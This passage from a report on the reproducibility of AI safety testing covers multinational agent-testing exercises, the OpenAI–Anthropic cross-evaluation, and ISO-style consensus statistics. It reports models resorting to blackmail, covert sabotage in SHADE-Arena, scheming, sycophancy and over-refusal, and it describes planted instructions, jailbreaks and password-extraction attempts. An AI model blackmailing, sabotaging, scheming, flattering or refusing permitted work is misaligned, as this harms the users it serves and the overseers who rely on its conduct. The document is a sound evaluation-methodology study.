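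The third exercise, in July 2025, had the same nine participants and was the largest the Network had run. It tested agents in two parts, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports in detail.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. That part used 156 tasks in English, which the institutes translated into eight other languages. Some tasks were harmful requests. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page contained a planted malicious instruction. A third group were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, for example by emailing the wrong one of two people with the same name.

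The institutes divided up this work instead of repeating it. Singapore ran the main test in every language on its own platform, Moonshot. The other institutes then graded what the agents had done, each in one to three languages. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's English grades, and Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks. The results therefore can't show whether a second laboratory would have got the same scores. They do show how far the judge models disagreed with people:

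| | Range across languages |
|---|---|
| Tasks passed by Model A, a larger closed model | about 33% to 57% |
| Tasks passed by Model B, a smaller open model | about 14% to 35% |
| Judge C's verdicts that differed from the human ones | 15% to 36% |
| Judge D's verdicts that differed from the human ones | 23% to 41% |

The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In some cases an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed it for going along with part of the task, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. One judge noted that the agent had started the task but still classified the response as an outright refusal.

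An overall rate of disagreement can hide large differences between kinds of task. In Farsi, Judge C differed from the human graders on 4% of the tasks with planted instructions but on 43.5% of the harmless requests. Testers who want to correct a judge's errors need a separate rate for each kind of task.

France found an avoidable weakness in the judges' instructions, which told the judge to work out the type of task before grading the agent, although the organisers already knew it. France wrote a version without this step and tried it on a different model. South Korea repeated the test on Model A at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, five times each, and found no significant difference in the pass rate.

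The human grades varied too. Some graders forced every task into a pass or a fail, while others more often marked tasks as impossible to assess. Canada's chapter gives Model A's English pass rate as 57.1% and France's gives 60%, even though they analyzed the same results. One chapter may have left the impossible cases out of the total. A registered protocol should specify such details, because a change in the denominator can look like a difference between models.

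The pass rates also mix safety with ability. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused or couldn't make the tools work, and agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. In Farsi, the agents often started harmful tasks but couldn't finish them because the translated tools broke down. The Canadian team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once. With 156 tasks, a difference of 2 percentage points is about three tasks, so they gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to small differences in pass rates.

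### Three institutes test hacking skills

The UK led the other part of the exercise, on cybersecurity. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office evaluated two open models as agents, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the AI Office among the institutions that ran the tests. The agents had to find hidden strings of text by solving security puzzles, 40 from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from InterCode. The puzzles test a dangerous capability, so a low score suggests a less dangerous model.

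The institutes first agreed on a baseline, with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes). Each then varied different settings. The main results pool the institutes' runs, so readers can't see how closely the three institutes' results would have matched at the baseline. But the exercise produced useful evidence on which settings a protocol has to fix.

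Temperature affected the two models differently. Model E solved fewer puzzles as the temperature rose, while Model F hardly changed. Model F's other sampling settings restricted it to the more likely next tokens, which probably limited the effect. Two testers who both report a temperature of 1.0 may therefore have different set-ups. (The list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F, but this contradicts the detailed analysis and is probably a slip.)

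Model E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit to 5 million brought almost no additional successes because the model often repeated itself without making progress. Model F tended to stop early instead. Before choosing a limit, testers should check the success rate at several limits, because the number of runs that hit the limit can be a misleading sign of whether a higher one would help.

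Repeated attempts were important because the same model often solved a puzzle in one attempt and failed it in another. On InterCode, this happened on 45 of the 79 puzzles for Model F and 39 for Model E. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Neither changing the prompts nor removing one of the agents' tools had a significant effect in the main statistical analysis. Agents often found a way around the missing tool. For example, an agent without the tool for running Python programs could still start Python from the command line, because the institutes had left it installed on the machine.

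Faults in the test itself were the most serious problem. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one InterCode puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues believe that the affected puzzles were still solvable, but that the faults may have lowered the success rates.

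Comparing scores between laboratories can't reveal this kind of fault. Every laboratory that uses the same files will have the same wrong file name, so their scores may agree closely and still understate the model's hacking ability. The remedy is to check, before the test begins, that every task can be solved in the environment the agents will use.

### One test, built twice

In a later exercise, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work and customer service. The two institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main grading criteria, but each built its own test environment. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the results for 11 scenarios and three models. Each institute ran every scenario ten times per model, for 660 runs between them.

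| | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: runs that met all safety criteria | 56.9% | 34.5% |
| Model B: runs that met all safety criteria | 35.5% | 13.5% |
| Model C: runs that met all safety criteria | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Model A: runs both fully safe and fully correct | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| Model B: runs both fully safe and fully correct | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| Model C: runs both fully safe and fully correct | 2.1% | 0% |

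Both laboratories ranked the models in the same order, but the rates were very different. Model A was fully safe and correct almost five times as often in Singapore as in South Korea. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to the set-up and the agent software. In South Korea's version, for example, the agent had to call up a simulated user as one of its tools, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user. A less accurate judge in one laboratory is unlikely to explain the gap, since people disagreed with the judge's safety verdicts 18% of the time in both.

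*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the full report covering 12 tasks, explains that the institutes kept these differences on purpose, to see the same problem under different conditions. This is a sensible way to check a broad conclusion. The finding that Model A handles data more safely than Model C is stronger because it held up in two independently built environments. But the exercise can't establish how often Model A is safe, because there is no reason to trust one laboratory's rate over the other's. Testers who want to measure reproducibility have to share the software as well as the scenarios.

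The exercise also shows how to handle agents that fail before they can do any harm. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, for example, so the institutes marked the criterion on leaking as not applicable and left it out of the safety score. In South Korea's runs, Models B and C met 59.5% and 59.6% of the remaining criteria, but 82% of Model C's criteria were not applicable, compared with 18.3% of Model B's. Model C's figure rests on only 47 verdicts and is weak evidence of how the model would behave if it were more capable. Any comparison of agents should report the share of criteria that didn't apply next to the safety score.

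### When developers test each other's models

In their 2025 exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the same six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran its own tests, so the exchange wasn't an inter-laboratory comparison.

Anthropic mainly used an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to comply with all requests. The auditor invented scenarios and played the user. The scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. An ordinary Claude Opus 4 judged the transcripts, which didn't identify the model being graded except in rare cases where the model named itself.

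Bowman and colleagues found that o3 generally behaved as well as the Claude models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. All six models showed some sycophancy, though it was less of a problem in o3. But o3 refused requests inappropriately in about 4% of the conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Some of these results, including o3's, depended on which Anthropic tool was used. Anthropic also ran a second auditor 50 times on each model, using Claude Sonnet 4 to look for ways to make the model misbehave. In that test, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

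OpenAI tested whether models follow their operator's instructions over a user's, resist jailbreaks, invent facts, or scheme (deceive people in pursuit of a goal). The Claude models were very good at protecting a secret password from users who tried to extract it. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least often.

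Reasoning didn't always improve the results. In one jailbreak test, where the model played a mathematics tutor who must not reveal the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Claude Opus 4 with it. Claude Opus 4 also schemed more with reasoning on than off. The two companies had chosen different reasoning settings for Claude, so they were in effect testing different versions of the same models.

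The automatic judge in OpenAI's jailbreak test made mistakes. In one example, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away old people, people with disabilities and families with babies. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to help with discrimination, and the judge marked this as safe. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and pointed out what fair housing law requires. The judge marked that response as a failure, although it didn't help the landlord discriminate.

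### Why neither company claimed a precise comparison

Both companies said they knew their own models better and had more access to them. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its software didn't support that model. OpenAI dropped some tests because the two companies' models handle instructions from application developers differently.

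Another obstacle was the agent software, which Anthropic had built for Claude. It passed tool calls as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations. It also failed to carry the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. SHADE-Arena, a test of secret sabotage, used each company's own tool mechanism but had the same problem with hidden reasoning. The Claude models succeeded at sabotage much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how capable the models were under these conditions. OpenAI's models may have looked safer on this test partly because they had lost their earlier reasoning.

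The origin of the prompts also biased the results. The Claude models did well in OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, which replayed attacks developed against OpenAI's own models. OpenAI had expected this, since the attacks didn't target weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios were biased against Claude, because Anthropic's researchers had designed them around its known weaknesses. The researchers also had to change the scenarios to make them work with o3 and o4-mini, which resorted to blackmail in 9% and 1% of runs respectively. Bowman and colleagues warn that these rates aren't comparable with the other models'.

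A company's own tests can therefore make its models look worse, because the tests target known weaknesses, or better, because the software suits the models. Nobody measured the size of either effect, so the results can't be corrected for them. The companies were right to be cautious, and the evidence from the exchange doesn't support a ranking.

The exchange still helped find problems, and Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models. A few more runs could also have made it an inter-laboratory comparison, if each company had run one of the other's tests on the same two models with the same judge. During the exchange, Anthropic was also working to release some of its test materials, including SHADE-Arena, for other developers and outside testers to use.

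### Who should run the comparison

There are four obvious arrangements:

| Who runs the test | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, each on its own models with a shared protocol | Full access and detailed knowledge of the models | Every tester wants its own model to do well |
| Developers, on each other's models | Fresh scenarios from a tester with no reason to be lenient | Prompts and software may suit one company's models |
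| Several government institutes | Independence from developers, and native speakers of many languages | A lot of coordination, and results that may not name the models |
| One central tester | The same set-up for every model | Nobody can see the central tester's own errors |

A central tester is the best choice for ranking models, because any oddities in its set-up apply to all of them. But those oddities may affect some models more than others, as Anthropic's tool problems showed. A second laboratory should therefore repeat the test on a few of the models, including at least one open model that anyone can check later.

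Developers can take part if they first show that their software works on a model that none of them made. Suppose five developers and two institutes test the same open model under the protocol above. If one developer measures a violation rate of 3% and the others measure between 7% and 8%, that developer's software or judge probably has a problem, which it should fix before testing its own model. A developer whose results match the others' may still test its own model differently, so an outside tester should rerun a random sample of the prompts on each developer's model.

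Institutes are well placed to coordinate such an exercise, but they would have to name the models. The agent exercises identified them only by letters. This probably makes developers more willing to cooperate and is fine for studying methods, but a buyer or regulator can't use a score for "Model A".

Several developments in 2026 could make outside testing more consistent. In December 2025 the Network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in San Diego to identify good practice in automated testing. NIST reported a preliminary consensus in February 2026, when the US institute had also released its own draft practices for public comment. The Network then completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul later that year. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*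 (2026), it is meant for third-party evaluators and covers four subjects:

- defining the purpose of a test and choosing benchmarks
- making results comparable, both in how testers generate the responses and in how they score them
- getting a model's best performance
- keeping logs and debugging.

These subjects closely match the causes of disagreement in the joint exercises. The Network plans further guidance, especially on agents. But even with guidance, testers still need the developer's consent to get access to a closed model. The cross-testing pact that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in September 2026 would deal with access for those two companies. Unless it also requires common tests, their results will still be hard to compare, as they were in 2025.

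The companies differ somewhat on how to continue. Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising, and think publishing test materials is easier to scale up. OpenAI found its tests fairly straightforward to run but wanted more standardised software, and saw a particular role for independent evaluators such as the US and UK institutes. Publishing the materials lets more laboratories repeat a test, but the prompts can then end up in training data.

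Cost will limit how often anyone can run the same test in several laboratories. In a post that UK AISI summarises, France's institute advises testers with limited resources to identify the decision the result will inform, then start with a light test that shows whether a fuller one is worthwhile. A light inter-laboratory comparison could use three testers, one open model and a few hundred prompts. With 400 prompts, a gap as large as the one between the first GSM8K scores would still be more than three times its standard error.

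## Setting a consensus value and judging each tester against it

When several testers have run the same test on the same model, the organisers need a value to compare the results with and a limit on how far from it a result may be. Laboratories that test water, food or blood take part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends them all the same sample and scores each result. ISO 13528, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2015), describes the statistics for this, and the current edition (ISO, 2022) makes only minor changes. Two related standards are ISO/IEC 17043, on how to run such schemes, and ISO 5725, on the precision of measurement methods.

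### Where the reference value comes from

ISO lists five sources for the reference value. Most have some equivalent for a safety benchmark:

| Source | In a chemistry laboratory | For a safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture | The organiser adds a known amount of a substance to a sample | Stored responses, of which a known number are unsafe |
| A certified material | A certificate states the sample's value and uncertainty | Would need a model whose true violation rate someone knows |
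| One reference laboratory | It uses a fully described method with a known uncertainty | Possible if the written protocol defines what the score means |
| Expert laboratories | They measure the sample before the exercise | Possible, for example with government institutes |
| The participants | The organiser takes the middle of their results | Always possible |

A known mixture of safe and unsafe responses is the most reliable option, but it covers only part of the test. Organisers could build a dummy model, a program that answers each of 400 prompts with a stored response. If 40 of the responses are unsafe under the written standard, the correct violation rate is 10%, and a tester that reports 4% has a fault in its software or its judge. A dummy can't show how a tester's system prompt or sampling settings would change a real model's behaviour, because its responses never change.

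ISO warns that a pure substance added to a sample is often easier to extract than the same substance occurring naturally. Similarly, responses that someone wrote to be unsafe may be easier to judge than those a model produced, so the stored responses should come from real models. The organisers should also disguise the dummy, since testers who recognise it may take more care than usual.

A reference laboratory is possible because a violation rate depends partly on the procedure used to measure it. Chemists measure similar quantities. The amount of metal that leaches out of soil, for example, has no fixed value until someone specifies how to do the leaching. A laboratory that ran a written protocol 50 times could therefore supply a good reference value for the violation rate under that protocol, but not for how the model treats real users.

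Few protocols are detailed enough for this yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NIST might become a reference laboratory. In July 2026 it announced a programme that tests models on data hidden from their developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But the programme tests models, so using it to check other testers would be new.

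Most exercises will therefore have to use a consensus value calculated from the testers' own results. The main danger is an error that most testers share. In an example from ISO, 21 laboratories reported a figure for mercury in animal feed. Nine found between 0.013 and 0.024 milligrams per kilogram, and the other twelve found between 0.037 and 0.053. The difference came from their methods, and all eight laboratories that used one particular method were in the low group. The organiser had an independent reference value of 0.044, so the nine low results failed.

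Without that reference value, the organiser might have used the median of the 21 results, 0.039, which is fairly close to the right answer. But if four more laboratories had used the low-reading method, the median would have dropped to about 0.024, and the twelve better laboratories would have looked wrong. Testers who share a lenient judge or a contaminated model could produce the same kind of false consensus. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a consensus value doesn't account for shared errors.

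ISO also allows separate reference values for methods that aren't comparable. The three institutes would have needed them on SQuAD 2.0, where each chose its own prompts.

### Finding the middle of the results

Suppose five developers and two institutes test the same open model and report violation rates of 3.0%, 7.1%, 7.2%, 7.4%, 7.5%, 7.8% and 7.9%. The mean is 6.8%, which is lower than six of the seven results. The median is 7.4%, and it would still be 7.4% if the lowest result had been zero.

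A robust mean is a compromise between the two. It uses all the results but limits the influence of extreme ones. One common version, which ISO calls Algorithm A, works as follows:

1. Start with the median, 7.4%. For the spread, take the median distance from it, 0.3 points, and multiply by 1.483, which gives 0.44. (The multiplier makes the result comparable to an ordinary standard deviation.)
2. Move any result that is more than 1.5 spreads from the centre to that limit. Here, 3.0% becomes 6.7%.
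3. Calculate the mean of the adjusted results and 1.134 times their standard deviation. These are the new centre and spread.
4. Go back to the original results and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In this example, the centre settles at about 7.4% and the spread at about 0.5 points. The ordinary standard deviation is 1.7 points, nearly all of it due to one tester.

If no tester has made a mistake, the median is less precise than the robust mean from Algorithm A. The median of 50 good results is about as precise as the ordinary mean of 33, while the robust mean is almost as precise as the ordinary mean of all 50. But the median can tolerate wild values in almost half of the results, and the robust mean in only about a quarter. For groups of three to five, ISO sees little advantage in the median unless the risk of poor results is unusually high. The risk is probably that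 high in AI testing, since one of the three institutes in the first joint exercise had to correct its score by more than 6 points.

### The z-score

The z-score states how far a result is from the reference value, in units of the spread that the organisers allow:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the tester's result, X is the reference or consensus value, and σ is the allowed spread. ISO gives the usual limits:

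- a z between −2 and 2 is acceptable
- a z beyond 2 in either direction, but short of 3, is a warning, and the tester should check its procedure
- a z of 3 or more in either direction is an action signal, meaning that the tester has to find the cause and correct it.

If competent testers' results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, about 5% of their z-scores will fall outside ±2 by chance, but only 0.3% will fall outside ±3. An action signal, which is a score outside ±3, therefore usually has a cause that someone can find.

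It is best to choose σ based on how the scores will be used. If an error of 4.5 points would mislead the people who use them, the organisers can divide 4.5 by 3 and set σ to 1.5 points, so that a tester that is off by 4.5 points gets an action signal.

The organisers could also use the spread of the results they receive, but this judges testers relative to each other, so most will pass even when all of them are poor. In a small group, it can make failure impossible. If the organisers use the ordinary mean and standard deviation of p results, no z-score can be further from zero than (p − 1)/√p. That limit is 2.3 for seven testers, and it takes at least 11 before anyone can reach 3, the threshold for failing. The tester who reported 3.0% therefore gets only a warning, with a z of −2.2. With the robust mean and spread, the same tester's z is about −9.

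Low violation rates need an extra rule. In one of ISO's examples, laboratories measured a pollutant in water. Their robust mean was 3.2 micrograms per litre and the allowed spread was 1.1, so a result of zero would have been within three spreads of the mean. The scheme therefore also rejected any result below a tenth of the amount the organiser had added. The same problem can arise with a consensus violation rate of 3.2% and an allowed spread of 1.1 percentage points. If a tester's software received only blank responses and counted them as safe, the tester would report 0%, and its z of −2.9 would be only a warning.

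Organisers also have to confirm that the model did not change during the exercise, especially if a company hosts it. ISO's stability check for samples would work here. The coordinator runs the test before and after the exercise, and the average result should change by less than 0.3σ, or 0.45 points if σ is 1.5.

### Repeatability and reproducibility as variances

Organisers can also base σ on an earlier study of the test's precision. Such a study splits each result into three parts: the overall average, the tester's own bias, and the random error of that run. If σr² is the variance between one tester's repeated runs and σL² is the variance of the biases, then:

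σR² = σL² + σr²

σr is called the repeatability standard deviation and σR the reproducibility standard deviation. To estimate σr², take the variance of each tester's runs and average these variances. To estimate σL², take the variance of the testers' averages and subtract σr²/n, where n is the number of runs per tester.

Testers A and B from the first section got violation rates of 6%, 7% and 6.5%, and of 11%, 12% and 11.5%. Each tester's runs have a variance of 0.25, so σr is 0.5 points. The averages, 6.5% and 11.5%, have a variance of 12.5, which makes σL² about 12.4 and σR about 3.6 points. Differences between the testers account for 98% of the total variance. Two runs by the same tester should be within about 1.4 points of each other 95% of the time (1.96 × √2 × σr), but the figure for two runs by different testers is about 10 points. More runs by each tester would barely reduce it. (Two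 testers are far too few for a firm estimate, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

For a later exercise in which each tester averages m runs, ISO gives this formula for the allowed spread:

σ = √(σR² − σr²(1 − 1/m))

If a large study had found σR = 1.6 and σr = 0.8, and each tester made three runs, σ would be about 1.5 points. The method works only if testers repeat their runs, because bias can't be separated from chance error in a single result.

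### Scoring the three institutes

The table applies this method to the 2024 GSM8K results. The institutes didn't publish an allowed spread, so the table uses an assumed value of 1.5 points. The consensus value is the median, which is 94.8% for the first results and 96.2% for the corrected ones.

| Institute | First result | z | Corrected result | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | −3.3 | 96.2% | 0 |
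| UK | 94.8% | 0 | 94.8% | −0.9 |
| US | 96.4% | 1.1 | 96.4% | 0.1 |

Singapore's first result gets an action signal, and the institutes found a cause in output parsing and length limits. But the signal depends on the assumed spread. If the organisers had assumed a spread of 2 points, the same result would have been only a warning, and at 2.5 points it would have passed.

The UK's first z-score is 0 because its result is the consensus value. In a group of three, the middle result always gets a perfect score, even if it is wrong. When Singapore corrected its result, the UK's z-score went from 0 to −0.9, although nothing had changed at the UK institute.

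### What a stated uncertainty covers

Singapore AISI gives the UK and US scores as 94.8 ± 0.6 and 96.4 ± 0.5 without defining the "±". The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions. If they are a random sample from all questions of that kind, the standard error of a score p is:

√(p(1 − p)/1,319)

This gives 0.61 points for the UK and 0.51 for the US, which match the published figures. The "±" is therefore probably one standard error for the choice of questions, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The standard error doesn't cover mistakes in the testing software. The same formula gives 0.83 points for Singapore's first result, which later rose by 6.3 points.

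It also gives the wrong answer when used to compare the UK and the US, because both institutes used the same questions. If those questions happened to be easier than usual, both scores would be too high, and most of the error would cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Treating the errors as independent ignores this and gives the 1.6-point difference a standard error of √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points, which makes the difference borderline at two standard errors.

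The comparison depends on the questions that only one tester's run got right. A difference of 1.6 points is about 21 of the 1,319 questions. Suppose the model got 40 questions right only in the US run and 19 right only in the UK run. The standard error of the difference is then √(40 + 19 − 21²/1,319)/1,319, or 0.58 points, and the difference is 2.7 standard errors. The standard error could range from about 0.3 to 0.8 points, depending on how many questions both runs got wrong. The institutes would need their question-by-question logs to calculate it.

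*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

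The same distinction applies to violation rates. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model responds unsafely to prompt i, and suppose a tester runs n prompts R times each. The variances of the average violation rate are then approximately:

- for these prompts only: average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nR
- for all prompts of that kind: variance of pᵢ / n + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nR

Suppose that out of 400 prompts, 20 draw an unsafe response half the time and the rest never do, so that the violation rate is 2.5%. The standard errors are:

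| | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| These 400 prompts | 0.56 points | 0.18 points |
| All prompts of that kind | 0.78 points | 0.57 points |

Repeated runs make the first figure very precise but do much less for the second, which mostly needs more prompts.

The first figure is the relevant one for an inter-laboratory comparison, because the testers all use the same prompts and the aim is to find out whether they get the same result. If the UK and US runs had been perfectly repeatable, the 21-question gap would have been a real difference between their set-ups, with no sampling error. A claim about how well the model does school mathematics in general needs the wider interval.

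Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and treat question difficulty as random, much as item response theory does. When they tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

The method can also show whether a model's results vary mainly between questions or between attempts at the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their results varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore be more useful for the logic task, and extra questions for the table task.

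Researchers have been calling for uncertainty statements in AI testing for some years. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argued in *Metrology for AI* that a benchmark is a measuring instrument and should come with a stated precision and a stated resolution (the smallest difference it can detect). A metre rule, for example, is too coarse to show which of two sheets of paper is thicker. Researchers routinely compare AI systems without checking whether the benchmark can detect the difference between them.

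Welty and colleagues used the example of WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. More than 1,500 publications had cited it, but it came without instructions on how to score a system against the ratings. They proposed that every benchmark should document its measurement procedure, and that any change to the guidelines should count as creating a new instrument. They also adopted the principle from metrology that nobody can know the true value of a quantity, which implies that a consensus value is only an estimate.

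The UK's National Physical Laboratory has also applied metrology to AI, though mainly to the outputs of machine-learning models used for measurement. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) insist in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* that a measurement is incomplete without a stated uncertainty.

For a safety score, a useful statement would be: "The violation rate on these 400 prompts is 6.5%, with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 points from five runs. This doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of prompts or judge." Testers who want to include the judge's contribution to the uncertainty can estimate it with Messing's method.

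### Scores based on the testers' own claims

The z-score ignores a tester's stated uncertainty. The E_n number tests whether the stated uncertainties can explain the tester's distance from the reference value:

E_n = (x − X) / √(U(x)² + U(X)²)

U(x) and U(X) are the expanded uncertainties of the result and the reference value. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard uncertainty, which gives a confidence interval of about 95%. If E_n is at least 1 or at most −1, the result is wrong or someone has understated an uncertainty. The zeta score is similar but uses standard uncertainties, and it has the same limits as the z-score.

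E_n is meant for a reference value from a separate laboratory. Suppose the US result for GSM8K were the reference. The expanded uncertainties would be 1.2 points for the UK and 1.0 for the US, so the UK's E_n would be −1.6/√(1.2² + 1.0²) = −1.02, just past the limit. But those uncertainties come from the choice of questions, and both institutes used the same ones. If each had instead stated a standard uncertainty of 0.2 points from repeated runs, E_n would be −2.8, and the UK's result would clearly disagree with the reference.

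A tester can pass this check with almost any result by claiming a huge uncertainty, such as ± 10 points, so organisers should publish the z-score as well. A tester with a poor z-score and a good zeta score knows how imprecise its results are, but they aren't precise enough for the purpose. If both scores are repeatedly poor, the tester has overlooked an important source of error. ISO also suggests querying any standard uncertainty more than 1.5 times the robust spread of all the results. Organisers can query implausibly small ones too.

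### Why three testers are too few for a consensus

A consensus value is itself uncertain, and a tester may get a bad z-score because the consensus is wrong. ISO estimates the standard uncertainty of a robust consensus as:

u(X) = 1.25 × s / √p

Here s is the robust spread of the results and p is the number of testers. The factor 1.25 reflects the lower precision of the median, and ISO uses it for other robust averages too, as a cautious estimate. Organisers may ignore this uncertainty if u(X) is less than 0.3σ. When the observed spread equals the allowed spread, that means 1.25/√p has to be less than 0.3, so p must be more than 17.4. About 18 testers are needed. (An annex to the standard is slightly stricter and says that 18 aren't quite enough for the median.)

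| Observed spread divided by allowed spread | Testers needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 |

The smaller numbers are less reassuring than they look, because results from only a few testers don't give a reliable estimate of their spread. Even with 20 testers, the estimate can easily be 30% too high or too low.

With three testers, the GSM8K exercise was far below these numbers. The first results are 4.9, 0 and 1.6 points from the median, so the robust spread is 1.483 × 1.6, or 2.4 points. That makes u(X) about 1.7 points, almost four times the limit of 0.45. In such cases ISO allows a modified score, called z′, which includes the uncertainty of the consensus:

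z′ = (x − X) / √(σ² + u(X)²)

Singapore's first result then has a z′ of −2.2 instead of a z of −3.3. The modified score is only a warning, although the result did need correcting. It protects testers from an unreliable consensus, but it also makes real faults harder to detect.

### What a handful of testers can do instead

The best solution is a reference value that doesn't depend on the participants. Organisers can then check even a single tester, a process that laboratories call a measurement audit. For a safety benchmark, the dummy model could provide the reference value for the software and the judge, and a reference laboratory that has run the protocol many times could provide one for the whole test. The organisers should also fix the allowed spread in advance, according to the purpose of the scores, because three or four results are too few to estimate it reliably.

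If there is no reference laboratory, the testers can publish the difference between each pair of results. With three testers there are only three pairs, and the testers can use the question-by-question logs to calculate a proper standard error for each difference. Readers can then see which testers disagree, but they can't tell from the differences whose result is correct.

Testing more models also helps distinguish systematic differences between testers from chance. If testers A and B run the same benchmark on eight models and A gets the lower violation rate every time, chance is an unlikely explanation, because with no real difference between them, one tester would be lower on all eight less than 1% of the time. Chemists often plot each laboratory's results for two similar samples against each other. A laboratory that is far too low on both probably has a systematic error, while one that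 is too low on one and too high on the other may have poor repeatability or may have swapped the samples. For AI testers, a swap could mean mixing up two models' files.

The organisers shouldn't average a tester's z-scores over different benchmarks, because the average can hide an error on one of them. A tester that marks too many responses as unsafe on one benchmark and too few on another could have an average near zero.

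If none of this is possible, ISO requires organisers to give no scores and to tell participants that there is no reliable reference value.

### Why corrected results no longer count as independent

After the corrections, the GSM8K results are 0, 1.4 and 0.2 points from the new median of 96.2%. The robust spread is therefore 0.3 points, and u(X) is about 0.2. This is well below the limit of 0.45, so by this formula, three testers seem to have been enough.

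But the formula is meant for testers who worked independently, and by then these three had debugged their software together. Testers who do this tend to stop looking for errors once their scores agree, so they would probably have missed an error that all three had made from the start. The corrected scores are therefore not three independent measurements of the model's accuracy.

Organisers should therefore calculate the consensus value and the z-scores from the first submissions. ISO allows them to correct or set aside obvious blunders, such as results in the wrong units, but only under a policy approved in advance. Doubtful results stay in, and robust methods limit their influence. If organisers exclude an outlier from the consensus, they still have to score the tester who submitted it.

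The testers need a second blind round, with a different model or new prompts, to find out whether a correction has worked. If Singapore's repaired software had matched the UK and US results on another open model at the first attempt, the match would have been independent evidence that the problem was solved.

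## How test prompts get into training, and how to find out

Testing with new prompts can show whether a tester has repaired its software. It can also show whether the model has learned from the old prompts, a problem that changing the software wouldn't fix. A developer can contaminate a model without intending to cheat, whether by accident, through ordinary safety training, or by using a benchmark score to choose which version to release.

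### How the prompts get in

The best-known route is pre-training, the stage when a language model first learns from an enormous collection of web pages. A benchmark posted online can enter that collection, along with articles and code that quote it. MLCommons points out that even developers with a policy against training on test data struggle to keep it out of datasets this large. A single copy may do little harm. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found, for a mathematics test, that the effect depended on the number of copies in the training data and that adding fresh data reduced it.

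Test material can also get into the smaller datasets that developers assemble by hand. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data, which the model's developers publish. At least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in the data for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The Olmo team had screened its data in the usual way and was reporting ZebraLogic scores. It has since fixed the error.

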